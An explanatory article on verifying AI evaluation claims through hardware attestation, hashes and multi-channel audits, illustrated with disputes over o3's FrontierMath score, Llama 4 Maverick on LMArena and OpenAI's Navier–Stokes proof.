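# Verifying the conditions and compute of AI evaluations through attestation

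## What developers claim about their evaluations and what attestation is

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies that build large models publish evaluation results when they release a new one, and customers, journalists and regulators use these results to compare models and judge their risks. The result is usually a percentage score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a set way of marking. An evaluation claim consists of the result and a statement, often implicit, that a particular model produced it on a particular edition of the test, under certain rules and with a certain amount of computing.

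Outsiders can seldom check the conditions of an evaluation, because the developer holds the model, runs the test on machines it owns or rents, and keeps the logs. A few arrangements give outsiders some access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess the company's models and safeguards from a secure room on its premises. Attestation is a more mechanical remedy. An attestation is a signed statement about the state of a computer system that another party can check. The signature normally comes from a key inside the hardware, so the checker depends less on the operator's word. The technique comes from ordinary computer security, where a company may want evidence that a laptop is running approved software before letting it onto the network.

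### The parts of an evaluation claim

FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is a good example because the institute documents its evaluation conditions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists most of them. It measures compute in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Part of the claim | What it settles | FrontierMath as Epoch AI runs it |
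|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model, at which settings, gave the answers | A dated release and a reasoning level, such as o4-mini of 16 April 2025 at high effort |
| Test set | Which questions, in which edition | 338 problems since June 2026, twelve of them public; scores normally come from the private ones |
| Harness and tools | The software that presents the items, supplies tools and collects answers | Python code, at most 30 seconds a run, with a fixed list of libraries |
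| Human help | What people did between question and answer | The same written instructions for every problem |
| Attempts | How many tries counted | One submitted answer per problem |
| Compute | How much calculation the model could spend | 1,000,000 tokens per problem, with a forced answer from 660,000 |
| Scoring | Who or what marks the answers, and how | One point or none |
| Date | When the run took place and which rules then applied | A version number that rises when the rules change |

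Each part can change a score, even when the evaluator works openly. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the institute raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Two months later it found a fault in its automatic grader that affected one of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, where each problem is worth about two percentage points. A preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% on the 290 private problems of the main set, but Epoch AI counted 21 of them as wrong only because the connection to the model kept failing. The June 2026 edition of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of all the problems.

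The date matters partly because developers revise what they have published. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra. The model's score on one reasoning benchmark was 98.6% in the draft for journalists and 99.99% on the live page. On another test, the score for Anthropic's competing model, Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between draft and final version are normal. That may well be so, but anyone quoting such a figure needs to know which version of the page it came from.

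### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI said o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, as Meyer recounted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025). Four months later OpenAI released a model under the same name. Epoch AI tested it and published a score of around 10%, on 18 April 2025 according to Crouse's *OpenAI’s o3* (2025).

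Epoch AI had taken no part in OpenAI's run, so it could only suggest possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more compute or a different selection of problems (an early set of 180, where Epoch AI used 290). OpenAI itself supplied a fourth possible reason. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* says the company confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for practical use and speed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's, while the headline figure came from the setting with the most compute.

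Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fifteen points each cause accounts for, but a second benchmark gives a rough idea. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the preview scored 75.7% within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The released o3 scored between 41% and 53%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The extra compute therefore raised the preview's score by about twelve points, while the released model scored at least 22 points below the preview's lower result. The comparison is loose, because the released model's compute also differed and puzzles are not research mathematics. Still, it makes the change of model at least as plausible an explanation as the difference in compute, which much of the discussion focused on.

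There was also a dispute about the test set. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Access does not prove misuse, but outsiders had no way to show misuse or rule it out.

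These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI later measured a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38% in its own runs. The dispute is still relevant because it involved two honest scores reported under one model name, with at least three of the eight parts in doubt.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a public leaderboard that rates models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised Llama 4 Maverick by citing a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" in its launch message, which Willison's *Llama 4* reproduces. That rating put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

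Meta released a different model for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model optimised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the customised model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then rated the public version, which finished below several older models, including GPT-4o.

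In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised variants and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. Meta said that it tries out many versions of its models. (Testing many variants and publishing only the best result is a separate problem, because every result may be genuine.) The votes were real, and the rating was correct for the model that earned it. Only the model version in the claim was wrong, and LMArena had no routine check that would have caught it.

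### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* answered the question with an AI system's proof that breakdown can occur under a smooth outside force.

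Nobody has to trust OpenAI on the mathematics. The company released the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the check. People must still make sure that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) accept the proof as technically correct, though they find its 166 pages very hard to learn anything from.

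OpenAI says that about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work with tools and exchange messages) reached the result 88 hours after the first agents started. It also reports that they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, and that a second model needed 17 more hours to write the formal version in Lean. These figures are at least consistent with each other. If all 10,000 agents had run throughout, each would have written 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second, which is an ordinary speed for a large model. But this check would expose only a careless falsehood, and readers can't confirm the account from the proof itself, which would look the same if 1,000 agents had taken a month to produce it.

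It is just as hard for outsiders to determine how much humans helped. OpenAI says its staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems, prompted them with the system's earlier solution of a related problem, replaced the model with a further-trained one during the run, and used a coding tool to carry the best ideas from group to group. This is a lot of steering, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting it, but outsiders would need the complete logs to tell how much it contributed.

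The most heated argument is about what the model had been exposed to. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on closely related equations using the same method, a smooth outside force. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, throughout. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions, got no answer, and has called for an independent investigation. He also says plainly that he is not making an accusation.

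OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release and that they accessed no specific user data, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that the assurance about access is narrower than an assurance about training. The company later went further and denied that the preceding two months of Codex prompts had influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Outsiders have only the company's statements to judge by. Whether the pair's work influenced the system does not affect the theorem, but it matters a great deal for assessing the model, because a system that finds such a route alone is more capable than one that has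 learned from somebody's drafts of it.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

The complaint that outsiders cannot check what AI developers say predates these cases. Much of the present agenda goes back to an April 2020 report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors from companies, universities and research institutes. It argued that statements of principle count for little unless developers make claims that others can verify. OpenAI's summary of the report lists ten mechanisms. Some are institutional, such as third-party audits and incident sharing, and others concern software, such as audit trails. Three concern hardware: security features for AI chips, including enclaves; computing power for academics to test industry's claims; and "high-precision compute measurement".

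Under that last heading, the paper asked only that one or more laboratories estimate in great detail the computing power used by a single project, and report what they learned about doing so more widely. Six years later, OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run gives the number of messages, tokens and hours, but not the number of arithmetic operations or chips. The two figures for the run's expense are of different kinds, and neither is a measurement that someone else could repeat. Quanta Magazine reports an estimate of several million dollars in computing costs from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, while Live Science reports company representatives as saying that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

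### The building blocks of attestation

Attestation rests on a few ideas from cryptography and computer security. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The file can even hold a large model's weights, the hundreds of gigabytes of numbers that make up the model. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

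A developer can therefore publish the hash of a model today and hand the model to an inspector next year, and the inspector can confirm that it is the same file. A published value that fixes something in this way without revealing it is a commitment. For a short or guessable secret a bare hash does not hide enough. If the answer to a test question is a whole number below a thousand, anyone can hash all thousand candidates and see which one fits. The remedy is to add a long random number *r* and publish

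*c* = H(*r* ‖ *x*),

where *x* is the secret, H the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. To open the commitment, its owner reveals *r* and *x*, and anyone can recompute *c*.

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer holds, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. A valid signature shows which key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but a developer can still sign a false test report. Attestation addresses this by keeping the private key inside a chip, where the developer should be unable to reach it. The chip signs only what its own circuits and protected software have recorded.

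Much of this signing concerns enclaves. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, so even the machine's operator can't see the code running there. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists commercial versions from Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and Amazon. (The guide applies "attestation" to assurances about an AI system's performance or fairness in general, a much wider sense than hardware engineers use.) Several groups have tried running evaluations inside enclaves.

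When software loads, the component that starts it first takes its hash, and this hash is its measurement. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the process as a cascade. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and that core can go on to measure an application. Many systems fold the results into one running value,

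*M*ₙₑw = H(*M*ₒₗd ‖ H(component)),

so that a program which loads late cannot erase the trace of what loaded before it.

Nothing measures the first component in the cascade, because nothing comes before it. That component and the signing key together form the root of trust, and all the other evidence depends on both being trustworthy. Usually the only basis for trusting them is the manufacturer's word.

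The last building block is a nonce, a fresh random number used to stop a machine from reusing an old report. Without it, a machine could run the approved software once, save the signed report and present it indefinitely. The checker sends the nonce to the machine and accepts only a report that contains it, which the machine cannot have signed before the nonce existed.

### One attestation from challenge to verdict

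Birkholz and colleagues wrote their architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most of the internet's technical standards and published the architecture as RFC 9334. The document is informational and not a standard, but its names for the roles are now widely used. The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself, the verifier examines that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. In an AI evaluation, the attester might be the developer's server, the verifier an auditing firm, and the relying party a regulator or a customer. The chip's manufacturer has a fourth role, the endorser, and vouches for the hardware.

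Suppose a developer claims a score of 60% on a private test, and all parties have agreed on a harness. A check could then run as follows.

1. The auditor prepares. It obtains the manufacturer's public key, the known-good measurements of the system software and the harness (RFC 9334 uses the term "reference values"), the hash of the model under discussion and a commitment to the test set.
2. The auditor sends the server a nonce.
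3. The server starts an enclave and loads the harness, and the hardware measures the software as it loads. The harness hashes the model's weights and the test file, runs the test and writes down the score.
4. The hardware signs a single message that contains the nonce, the measurements, the two hashes and a hash of the results. This is the evidence.
5. The auditor checks that the signature belongs to a key for which the manufacturer vouches, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that every measurement and hash has the expected value. It also applies its own policy, and might for instance refuse a chip whose built-in software has a known flaw.
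6. The auditor signs a verdict, the "attestation result", and the regulator decides what to do with it. A regulator may reasonably ask for more than the auditor did.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If the signed message left out the results, it would show only that an approved harness had loaded on a genuine chip, and readers would still have to take the developer's word for the 60%. With the hash of the weights, LMArena could have settled the Maverick affair quickly by comparing it with the hash of the public download.

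A nonce shows that evidence was signed recently, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the system may have collected the values in that evidence long before. For example, a server that measured its software at start-up in March can sign those measurements with a new nonce in June. A careful verifier therefore asks that the enclave start after the nonce arrives, or that each measurement carry a trustworthy timestamp. Birkholz and colleagues add that many enclaves have no trustworthy clock of their own.

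RFC 9334 describes two ways to deliver the evidence. In the passport model, the developer sends its evidence to the auditor, receives a signed verdict and shows it to whomever it likes, as a traveller shows a passport at many borders. In the background-check model, the developer gives the evidence to the regulator, who forwards it to a verifier that the regulator trusts. This makes the regulator less dependent on the developer's choice of auditor, but more parties see the evidence. Since evidence can reveal details of a company's machines and software, developers have a reason to prefer the passport model.

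## How separate checks combine

A developer could give an auditor three true statements: the released model has a certain hash, the agreed test set has another, and a certain server contains genuine chips. None of them shows that the developer ran this model on this test set using that server. The developer might have used a stronger model to answer the questions.

### One record for one run

The remedy is binding, which means tying all the elements to the same run under one signature. If *n* is the auditor's nonce and *k* the private key inside the chip, the record is

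*R* = H(model) ‖ H(harness) ‖ H(test set) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(output) ‖ *n*,

together with the signature Signₖ(*R*). Because the signature covers the whole string, nobody can lift the output from one record and put it into another. Each element blocks a different substitution.

| Element left out | What a cheat could swap |
|---|---|
| Model | A stronger or specially tuned model for the released one |
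| Harness | Software that supplies extra tools or hints for the agreed software |
| Test set | Easier questions, or questions the model has trained on, for the agreed ones |
| Settings | A larger token budget or a higher reasoning level for the stated one |
| Output | Corrected answers, or answers from another run, for the real ones |
| Nonce | An old record for a new one |

The signing software must hash the same bytes it uses, or someone could swap them between the hashing and the run. It must also hash all of the output. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to discard 82 because the reading might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A chip could sign a correct hash of such a reading, but the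 hash would cover only the beginning of the page. The auditor also needs a count of runs that the developer cannot reset, because a nonce does not stop a developer from running the test twenty times with the same nonce and submitting the best run.

Large models make binding harder because they run on several chips. The server's main processor (CPU) usually runs the harness, graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the model's arithmetic, and each chip signs its own report. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, in which a lead attester collects the other parts' evidence and passes it on. A developer could still pair a genuine CPU report from one server with a genuine GPU report from another. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE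 and two companies, prevents this by deriving the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the CPU's. These might be the auditor's challenge and a hash of the public key that protects the connection. The auditor can then recompute the GPU's nonce and reject any report with a different one. In a server with eight GPUs, every GPU must report, and if one fails, the whole machine fails the check.

Each of these nine reports covers a different part of the machine, so the auditor needs all of them to be true. Eight uncompromised GPUs cannot make up for a compromised CPU. Channels provide redundancy only if each could expose the same false claim.

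### Checks that fail together

Suppose that one evaluation claim in ten is false, and that three independent checks each examine the whole claim. Each catches 70% of false claims and passes 95% of honest ones. These inputs are illustrative and come from no measurement. A false claim then passes all three checks with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and an honest one with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so

P(false | three passes) = (0.1 × 0.027) / (0.1 × 0.027 + 0.9 × 0.857) ≈ 0.0035.

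The chance that the claim is false has fallen from 10% to about 0.35%. One check would have brought it to 3.4% and two to 1.1%.

The three checks may also share a point of failure, such as a vendor key that could be compromised. If there is a 20% chance that this failure makes all three miss a false claim, and honest claims pass as often as before, a false claim gets through with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 0.22. The chance that a claim that passes all three is false is then about 2.8%, eight times what it was without the shared failure. Adding more checks that rely on the same key hardly helps. A fourth lowers the figure to 2.7%, but with ten it rises to 3.6%, because 40% of honest claims fail at least one check and false claims make up more of those that pass. A fourth check that does not rely on the key lowers the figure to 0.9%.

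People in AI safety often multiply failure rates in this way and call the approach defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which ten safety techniques each fail independently one time in ten, so all ten fail together one time in ten billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without stating how much protection each one adds, and it asks for a correction wherever the layers' failures are not independent.

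The assumption that separate checks fail independently is often wrong. Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately to one specification would seldom make the same mistake, but when Knight and Leveson tested 27 such programs, they failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recount. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. It also reports a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had coding agents based on 23 AI models write 48 versions of the original program and again found substantial shared failure. Two auditors with no vendor or code in common may therefore still miss the same well-made fraud.

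Reliability engineers express the problem as a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to audits of AI agents. If γ is the probability of the shared failure and *q* the probability that a check misses a fault for reasons of its own, a fault escapes *m* checks with probability

γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵐ,

which never falls below γ however many checks there are. In the example γ is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3. Each check misses 44% of false claims, 20 of those 44 points come from the shared failure, and the beta factor is about 0.45.

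That is close to the one measured case Ghanem and Al-Bander offer, in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. This implies a beta factor of at most about 0.46. The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of deliberately different design, and at 0.05 the example's figure would be about 0.5% instead of 2.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the judges were marking text, not auditing. A chip's signature and a power meter have much less in common than two language models, so 20% may be too pessimistic for a well-chosen set of channels.

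The example also understates the risk because it assumes that failures happen by chance, whereas a developer who wants to cheat will look for a weakness the checks share. If that developer has obtained the vendor's key, all three checks are certain to miss the cheating.

Whether an auditor shares tools with the system it audits can matter more than who pays and appoints the auditor, which is how people usually judge independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often an audit would find and report a hidden instruction that has misled an AI agent. An outside firm that uses the same family of model as the agent would do so 8.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the company's own staff using unrelated tools. Both figures depend on assumed values, including that internal staff report only 60% of what they find. The ranking would hold under fairly large changes in those values.

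### What each channel covers

The table below shows how far each of the main channels could verify the eight parts of an evaluation claim. "Full" means a working version of the channel would settle that part if the people in the last column are honest and competent, and "some" means it would narrow the possibilities. These ratings are judgements, and several of the channels exist only as prototypes or designs.

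| Channel | Model | Test set | Harness | Human help | Attempts | Compute | Scoring | Date | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | some | some | some | – | – | – | – | some | The developer, for the link between the files and the score |
| Attested enclave | full | full | full | some | some | some | full | some | The chip's maker and whoever reviewed the harness |
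| Zero-knowledge proof | full | full | some | – | – | some | some | – | Whoever wrote and reviewed the proof system |
| Repeated computation | full | full | some | – | – | some | full | – | Whoever repeats it and the maker of their chips |
| Network tap | some | some | some | some | some | some | – | full | Whoever made and installed the tap |
| Power meter | – | – | – | – | some | some | – | full | Whoever made and installed the meter |
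| Inspector on site | – | some | some | some | some | – | some | full | The inspector and the inspector's employer |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | some | some | some | some | some | some | some | some | Employees who know the facts and are free to speak |

No single check can establish how much human help, how many attempts or how much compute went into a result. An enclave records only what happened inside it, so it would not show that a developer had rehearsed the test on another machine beforehand. A network tap, which copies the data passing between machines, complements the enclave because it can show some of what the enclave misses and can come from a different manufacturer than the chip.

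Other pairs of checks are less independent than they seem. If an auditor repeats a computation on the same brand of chip the developer used, a hidden fault in the chip's design could affect both runs. All the checks that compare hashes also depend on one list of expected values. If the auditor's list has the wrong hash for the released model, the enclave, the proof and the repeated run will all confirm the wrong model.

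### Layered proposals for AI agreements

The most detailed plans for combining channels concern treaties between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. This RAND working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six "largely independent" layers: security features inside the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

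Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as declared, that it met the rules (this is where evaluation results belong), that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat needs to beat the inspectors at only one task, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest task. Each layer has a method for every task, so a second layer gives the inspectors a second chance at each one. For evaluations, Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on separate trusted chips, possibly with different questions. A hacked chip or a leaked test set would then spoil only one of the two results.

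The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones. Anyone sabotaging a chip's design needs accomplices, and one interviewee with chip manufacturing experience said that such a change requires several levels of sign-off. Developers' published lists name 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and many of these people could notice a large violation. Baker and colleagues accept that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

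"Largely independent" somewhat overstates how separate the checks are. The paper says that many of the technical methods need the same kind of secure hardware and software and might share solutions, so a flaw in a shared solution could undermine every method that relies on it. It also predicts that cheaters could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

The plan also provides less assurance for a single evaluation than for a treaty, because an evaluation may need only a few chips for a few hours. Baker and colleagues point out that small jobs can go undetected within the sensors' margin of error, and that few people need to know about them. Of the plan's six layers, only the chips' own features and the network taps might still work at that scale. An evaluator can recover some of the lost assurance by running the test on dedicated, metered machines.

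Other proposals differ mainly in what they would combine. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat every tool as imperfect and combine tools so that one covers another's weakness. They estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often stand in for technology that isn't ready. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort proposals by whether they aim to stop the uncontrolled acquisition of resources, detect capacity outside the control regime, or prevent escape from it. This sorting reveals gaps that a count of methods would miss,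 since five methods for one problem leave the other two unaddressed.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes furthest on independence by ruling out any single chain of trust. Ideally, each network tap would consist of several very simple devices that come from different supply chains and compare their results. When the inspectors ask for a closer look, each side examines the same records on computers it trusts, and no finding leaves the site unless the two agree. An auditor and a developer could use the same arrangement without having to trust each other's hardware.

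### Cost, false alarms and secrets

The main objection to multi-channel attestation is that every channel costs money, raises false alarms and gives somebody another view of the developer's secrets.

Verifying a treaty could be expensive. Baker and colleagues note that precise measurement might require a sensor or a tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean millions of devices. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Verifying an evaluation is easier because only the machines that run the test need the equipment.

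False alarms are a more serious difficulty. In the worked example with independent checks, 14% of honest claims fail at least one of the three. Out of 1,000 claims, 128 honest ones and 97 false ones would fail, so most developers under suspicion would be innocent. The auditor could instead accept any claim that passes at least two of the three checks. Fewer than 1% of honest claims would then fail, but the chance that an accepted claim is false would rise from 0.35% to 2.4%.

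It is better to treat a failed check as the start of an inquiry. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and a temporary halt or partial penalty. Cankaya adds that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but that excusing every fault would do little to deter cheating. Both sides should therefore test the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like, and agree on a procedure for deciding whether a fault was due to error or malice. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors whose performance has been measured to publish their false alarm rate alongside their detection rate, because a check that flags everything would have a perfect detection rate.

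A network tap or sensor could contain hidden spying functions, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. In Cankaya's design, only hashes leave the site during normal operation, and the developer recomputes them from its own copy of the data to check that the tap has sent nothing else. A malicious device could still leak one bit at a time by failing on purpose, so the two sides would agree in advance how many faults to tolerate. These measures would probably reassure a developer about the tap itself, but Cankaya presents the system as a working draft and invites specialists to find its mistakes.

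## Identity checks on models, test sets and people

Before an auditor can compare hashes, someone must establish which file is the released model, which file is the agreed test, and who approved the harness.

### Hashes of weights and test sets

Developers usually identify a model by its name and a model card, a document that describes the model's training, intended use and test results. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. A hash of the weights is a stricter check because it shows whether an evaluation run used the file the developer committed to beforehand.

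The hashed file may still not be the model that customers use. A developer could publish the hash of a model it built to do well on the test, run the test honestly on that model and sell a different one. Customers can't hash the model they use, because they receive only its answers. Even with the right weights, a product's behavior also depends on the filters, settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's question) that the developer adds. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt, a change that would not have affected a hash of the weights. The company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

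A hash can also be too strict. To save memory, companies often serve a quantised copy of a model, whose weights they have rounded to fewer bits, and its hash bears no resemblance to the original's. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address both problems with a series of enclaves:

1. The first enclave takes in the original model, makes the quantised copy and signs a statement that links the two hashes.
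2. The second runs the audit. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the copy, the audit code and the test data to the score, and publishes it in a public log.
3. The third serves customers. It fetches the audit record, hashes the model it has received and stops if the hashes don't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties together the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

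A customer who checks that last statement knows that the audited weights produced the answer, provided the hardware is sound. If the company audits the copy and serves the original, the score only approximates the original's, because rounding changes a model's behaviour somewhat.

With a test set, the order of events matters most. Suppose the developer commits to the weights, then the test's owner commits to the questions, and only then does the run begin. This order prevents the developer from training the evaluated model on questions it first saw during the run, and the owner from changing the questions after the scores are known. Neither commitment rules out earlier access to the questions. OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath questions and solutions before it announced o3's score, and a commitment to the test set would have been valid despite that access.

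The owner of a test set can commit to each question separately, using a different random number for each, and publish one hash of the whole list. It can then open a few questions for inspection and keep the rest secret for later tests. But a developer that writes its own test could commit to ten test sets and open only the one on which its model did best. Auditors can detect this if they accept only commitments recorded in a public log from which nobody can delete entries.

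### Signing keys and the people who hold them

The hash of the harness shows which program ran, but not whether the program is fair, so somebody has to review it. Reviewers read the source code, build the program from it and sign the program's hash with a private key. The auditor keeps a list of the public keys it accepts and the organisation behind each one. It can also ask for more than one signature, such as from any two of the developer, the test's owner and an independent laboratory. A thief would then need two keys, and if one party lost its key, the other two could still sign.

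A valid signature proves that somebody used the key. The holder may have lent it to a colleague or signed without reading the code, or malicious software on the holder's laptop may have requested the signature. A key in a hardware token is hard to copy, but anyone with the token and its PIN can sign. An auditor who receives a signature over a network usually cannot compare the signer's face with an identity card, as an exam centre can with a candidate.

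AI agents make it even harder to tell who approved something. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Other organisations let agents inherit an employee's credentials, so an approval in an engineer's name may come from a program the engineer left running. It is better to give each agent its own key and a signed grant that names the person who authorised the agent and lists what it may do. An agent that delegates work to another should be able to remove permissions from that list but not add any. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying delegation chains with more than one step. For now, a signature on a harness is only about as reliable as the signing organisation's control over its keys.

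### A two-sample test step by step

People without access to the weights or the hardware can still examine a deployed service through its answers. Asking the model its name is not enough, because the system prompt can change the answer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used the system prompt to tell three other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally identified themselves as LLaMA.

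*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a statistical test that much later work uses or tries to improve on. A language model normally chooses each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so it rarely gives the same long answer twice. The test therefore compares many answers from the service being checked with many from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights running on the auditor's own machine.

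1. The auditor chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. The auditor sends each prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to the reference, at the same settings. This gives about 250 answers from each.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the service returns only text, the auditor compares characters instead.
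4. The auditor calculates

   *D* = *A*(reference, reference) + *A*(service, service) − 2*A*(reference, service),

   where each *A* is the average agreement between two answers from the sources in brackets. If answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources at only 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources run the same model, *D* should be close to zero.
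5. The auditor finds out how large *D* can get by chance, by drawing both sets of answers from the reference and repeating the calculation 1,000 times. A cheaper method is to shuffle the answers between the two sets.
6. The auditor sets a false-alarm rate. At 5%, the test flags the service only if its *D* is larger than 95% of the values that arose by chance.

The power of a test is the probability that it flags a model that is different. Gao and colleagues tried their test on models they had quantised or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text), and its median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught every replacement by an unrelated model, but for some swaps within the Llama family it caught only about three-quarters of cases. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

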